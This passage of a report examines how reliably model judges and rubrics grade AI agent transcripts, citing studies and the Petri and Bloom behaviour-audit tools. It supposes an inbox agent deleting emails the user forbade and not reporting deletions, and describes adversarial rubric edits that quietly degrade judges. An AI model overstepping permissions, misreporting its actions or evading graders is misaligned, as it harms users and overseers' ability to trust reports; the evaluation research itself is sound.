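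Weighted subcriteria may also have been a poor fit for the harmful requests. The experts' grade for these requests was based on a single question, and was the number of people, out of three, who said the chatbot had carried out the request. Averaging several subcriteria tends to produce scores in the middle, even when all three people gave the same answer.

More structure sometimes helped weaker judges. The biology rubrics list up to 22 items, and asking about each one separately reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once. All five judges date from 2024 and 2025 and none was a reasoning model, so the results may not hold for current models.

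The report's headline result is that the simple method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This figure compares the five judges with weaker models that used the same simple rubric, so it measures the effect of the choice of model. It doesn't measure the benefit of having a rubric, because every judge in the study used one.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* goes further and warns that a bad rubric can be worse than none, citing a drop in GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. The figures come from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), in which two models picked the better of two answers on the JudgeBench and PPE datasets. The rubrics were written by language models.

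| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined by the study's own method | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |

Rubrics written from the question alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points in all four cases. On JudgeBench, both judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so unless the study counted ties as errors, these rubrics must have led them towards the worse answer. JudgeBench consists of hard problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a wrong answer can be tidy and complete. A rubric that rewards those qualities would lead judges towards such an answer.

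The rubrics were much better when they were written with sample answers in view, but even then they clearly beat having no rubric in only one of the four cases. Only the refined rubrics did so in all four. People also find it hard to write rubrics before seeing any answers. The developers in Shankar and colleagues' study, for example, changed their criteria after seeing the model's output. The company should therefore read a few dozen of the inbox agent's transcripts before it writes any criteria.

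A rubric's usefulness also depends on who writes it. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics that model judges wrote for themselves with rubrics written by people. According to the survey, the human rubrics raised accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 pairs of answers. The models' rubrics focused on features such as format and length and often missed unstated requirements, including safety. Giving the models more computing time didn't close the gap. For the inbox agent, a model might include a criterion for the layout of the closing message but none for asking before deleting. The comparison is somewhat biased towards human rubrics, because the "correct" answer in each pair is the one that people preferred, and the people who wrote the rubrics probably shared many of the same standards.

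A company with a limited budget may gain more from a better judge than from a longer rubric. In a study by Jayarao and colleagues that the survey describes, judges that reasoned before answering were about 10 percentage points more accurate than judges that didn't. Rubrics helped only marginally and required more than eight times the computation.

The survey also cites a mathematical argument against relying on any fixed list of criteria. For any list, however carefully chosen, there is some possible standard of quality that does not correlate with its scores. The argument has less force against a rubric for one task, which has to match only the standard that applies to that task. But it is a reason not to reuse the inbox rubric for, say, an agent that writes software, where the most serious breach might be disabling a test.

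### Checking grades against the truth

Some rubric items have a right answer that people can establish by reading carefully. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 such cases, each pairing one item with one piece of work by an AI system. The work was either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), or the transcript of a coding agent, averaging about 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

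The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of an evaluator's accuracy on the satisfied items and accuracy on the unsatisfied items.

| Evaluator | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Human labellers, before the recheck | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The best models did about as well as the people, even though the final labels came from the people's own work. Even so, the remaining errors add up. Suppose a rubric has ten items and a judge gets each one right 89.4% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only about a third of the time:

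$$0.894^{10} \approx 0.33$$

Errors also matter more when breaches are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inbox transcripts contain a breach, and a judge catches 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 10% of the other transcripts. It flags 18 real breaches and 98 harmless transcripts, so about 84% of the transcripts it flags are harmless. The company would need a person to read the flagged transcripts before acting on them.

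Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain. In a simplified case from the dataset, a user asks a coding assistant for a secret key. The assistant rightly refuses, but cites a hidden rule that its instructions told it not to mention. The judge is asked whether the assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions, and wrongly answers yes because the refusal was correct.

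Which models were too strict and which were too permissive depended on the kind of work. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more permissive and Opus was strict. A company that chooses a judge for its strictness on one kind of work may find it lenient on another.

The three judges often failed on different cases. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. But if overlap means the cases both judges in a pair missed, as a share of those at least one missed, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7% at these error rates. Combining the three judges should therefore correct many errors, though fewer than if their errors were independent.

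The way judges applied the items greatly affected their accuracy on the long transcripts. When the researchers asked for four or five verdicts in one call, every judge they tested became less accurate on coding transcripts, often by ten percentage points or more. On research reports, the effect was small and mixed. Telling judges to require explicit and complete evidence raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on coding transcripts by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. These tests used only about 170 coding cases, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but they show that an instruction that helps one judge can harm another.

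The dataset contains only yes-or-no items, and the researchers removed about 6% of the original items because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. The results therefore apply to questions such as "Did the agent report every deletion?" but don't show how well judges can rate how serious an unreported deletion was.

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested scores for whole transcripts. AI agents received raw measurements of which genes were active in different parts of a tissue and had to reach a specific scientific conclusion. A program checked the final answer, and four model judges scored 792 transcripts with rubrics that listed the important steps in each analysis, such as making the right biological comparison.

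The judges agreed closely. The correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.93, and their scores typically differed by about 6 points out of 100. The correlation between the four judges' average score and actual success was only 0.24. More judges would hardly have helped. With judges who agree this closely, the average of four is already about 98% reliable, and removing the remaining disagreement would raise the correlation only from 0.240 to about

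$$\frac{0.24}{\sqrt{0.98}} \approx 0.242$$

The figure of 0.24 makes the judges look worse than they were, however. Only 47 of the transcripts, or 5.9%, ended in success, and a correlation with such a rare outcome can't easily be high. Successful transcripts scored 72.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 45.8. With a share $p$ of successes, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{(72.2 - 45.8)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\text{standard deviation of all scores}}$$

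If half of the transcripts had succeeded, with the same averages and spread within each group, the correlation would have been about 0.46. If someone picked one successful and one unsuccessful transcript at random, the successful one would have the higher score 79% of the time, a figure that doesn't depend on how common success is.

The scores are useful for choosing which transcripts to read first but too weak to certify success. Only about a third of the transcripts in the top-scoring tenth had reached the right conclusion.

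The judges may still have scored what the rubrics asked for. An agent that completes most of the difficult steps but fails at the last one deserves a high score for progress. The program may also have rejected some valid conclusions that the researchers hadn't anticipated. Diks and colleagues use the rubric scores only to diagnose where agents go wrong, and rely on the program to decide whether they succeeded. The correlation of 0.93 between judges would not, on its own, have shown the need for that distinction.

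### Small changes in wording

Adding a rubric gives a judge more wording to react to. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested how model judges respond to changes in the written policy they use to decide whether an AI system's behaviour is safe. Some changes only reworded the policy, while others replaced a strict standard with a lenient one. A good judge should change its verdicts only when the standard changes.

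When the standard became more lenient, at least 99% of the changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, for every judge. The direction of the changes was thus nearly always right, although the survey of rubrics lists responding to thresholds among the tests that judges broadly fail. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts. A safety team that edits its policy and sees fewer unsafe verdicts therefore can't tell whether the new standard or the new phrasing is responsible.

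Some changes of verdict are worse than others. The researchers used people's judgements of which cases were ambiguous to separate understandable changes from unreasonable ones. For example, a judge might understandably change its verdict on whether "suggest" allowed the inbox agent to archive a thread, because the case was close. Changing its verdict on a permanent deletion that the user had forbidden would show that the judge is unreliable.

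Even the way the instructions describe the judge can affect its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with several versions of its instructions for deciding whether a response was harmful. In all four of the study's conditions, the judge labelled more responses harmful when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" or an expert in safety assessment.

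The study treats these versions as equivalent, which is debatable. The stricter ones also described the judge as examining responses individually or using detailed rubrics, which a judge could reasonably take as an instruction to be thorough. The study had no correct labels, so it can't show which version was more accurate, and it relied mainly on one judge. But it shows that two companies can't compare their rates of harmful responses unless their judges had the same instructions.

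Someone could also exploit this sensitivity. The survey reports that Ding and colleagues lowered accuracy on a chosen subject by up to 27.9% by making small, natural-looking edits to a rubric. Results on the usual public benchmarks stayed about the same, so checking the edited rubric on them would not have revealed the problem.

The inbox company can test its rubric with a few rewrites. It could replace "a decision the user had kept for herself" with "a decision the user had not handed over" and have the judge regrade 50 transcripts. Any change in the grades beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the wording. It could then change the standard, for example by giving a 4 to every unauthorised deletion, not only permanent ones, and check that grades rise on the transcripts this affects and stay the same on the others.

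### Graders in automated behaviour audits

Some tools both try to provoke misconduct from an AI system and grade it. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the users and tools that a target model interacts with, and a judge then scores the transcript on several dozen qualities, such as deception. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a description of one behaviour, generates situations that might elicit it, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

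For Bloom, Anthropic had people score 40 transcripts and compared their scores with those of eleven judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the top correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The true value is probably a little lower than 0.86, because the top-scoring judge of eleven is likely to have benefited from chance on these transcripts.

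Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale, which is reassuring for clear cases. But Bloom also reports how often transcripts score 7 or more, and that figure depends on cases near 7. A judge that scored everything two points too low would keep its correlation of 0.86 but miss many transcripts that should score 7 or more. The judge in *Pressure Reveals Character* also correlated strongly with people but often chose a different category than they did.

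Anthropic also tested whether Bloom could distinguish an ordinary model from one instructed to behave in an unusual way. It did so for nine of the ten behaviours tested. For the tenth, self-promotion, people read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. Because the differences were known in advance, this is stronger evidence than agreement alone, although deliberately induced misbehaviour is probably easier to spot than the ordinary kind.

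Bloom's figures don't carry over to Petri, which has different instructions and scores many qualities at once. Scoring many at once is a reason for caution, because Peng and colleagues found that judges giving several verdicts per call made more errors on long transcripts. Anyone who relies on one of Petri's scores could check it by having people grade a few dozen transcripts for that quality alone, including some close to their cutoff.

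### Why the results conflict

Peng and colleagues found that judges of coding transcripts were more accurate when they verified items one at a time. Dev and colleagues found that using separate items raised GPT-4.1's error on agent transcripts from 3.8% to 8.6%. Transcript length can't explain the difference, because both studies used long transcripts. The results may differ because the researchers measured correctness differently. Peng and colleagues compared each verdict with the right answer for that item, while Dev and colleagues compared the total of the verdicts with an expert's overall grade. An expert may treat one missing step as fatal and another as trivial, so a judge can answer every item correctly and still arrive at the wrong total.

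If that is the explanation, better weights or a decision table should remove most of the error. Dev and colleagues didn't test this for separate items. They adjusted the weights of their subcriteria using synthetic examples, but suspect that the result fitted those examples too closely. The two studies also used different generations of models, and nobody has rerun either comparison with the other's judges.

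Whether structure helps also depends on the kind of quality being judged. The lawyers in JudgmentBench ranked legal writing better by comparing pieces than by using rubrics, and such writing has no official answer that a rubric could supply. Human evaluators have also disagreed under highly structured schemes such as CVSS and RoB 2. With RoB 2, agreement improved after the researchers wrote instructions for answering the questions about one particular treatment. This fits the idea that specific information helps more than general structure, but nobody has tested this directly on grades for conduct.

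The company could run such a test on the inbox agent by writing 100 pairs of transcripts, identical except that in one of each pair the agent also deletes an email it should have left alone. The same judge would grade them all under four sets of instructions: a short description of each grade and the full rubric, each with and without facts about the user's instructions and the email service. If the grade rises for 70 of the pairs under one set and for 85 under another, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Another 100 pairs, differing only by twenty harmless steps, would show how often the grades change when they shouldn't. If the facts help as much without the rubric as with it, the company can replace its thirty criteria with one page about how the email service works and what the user has allowed.
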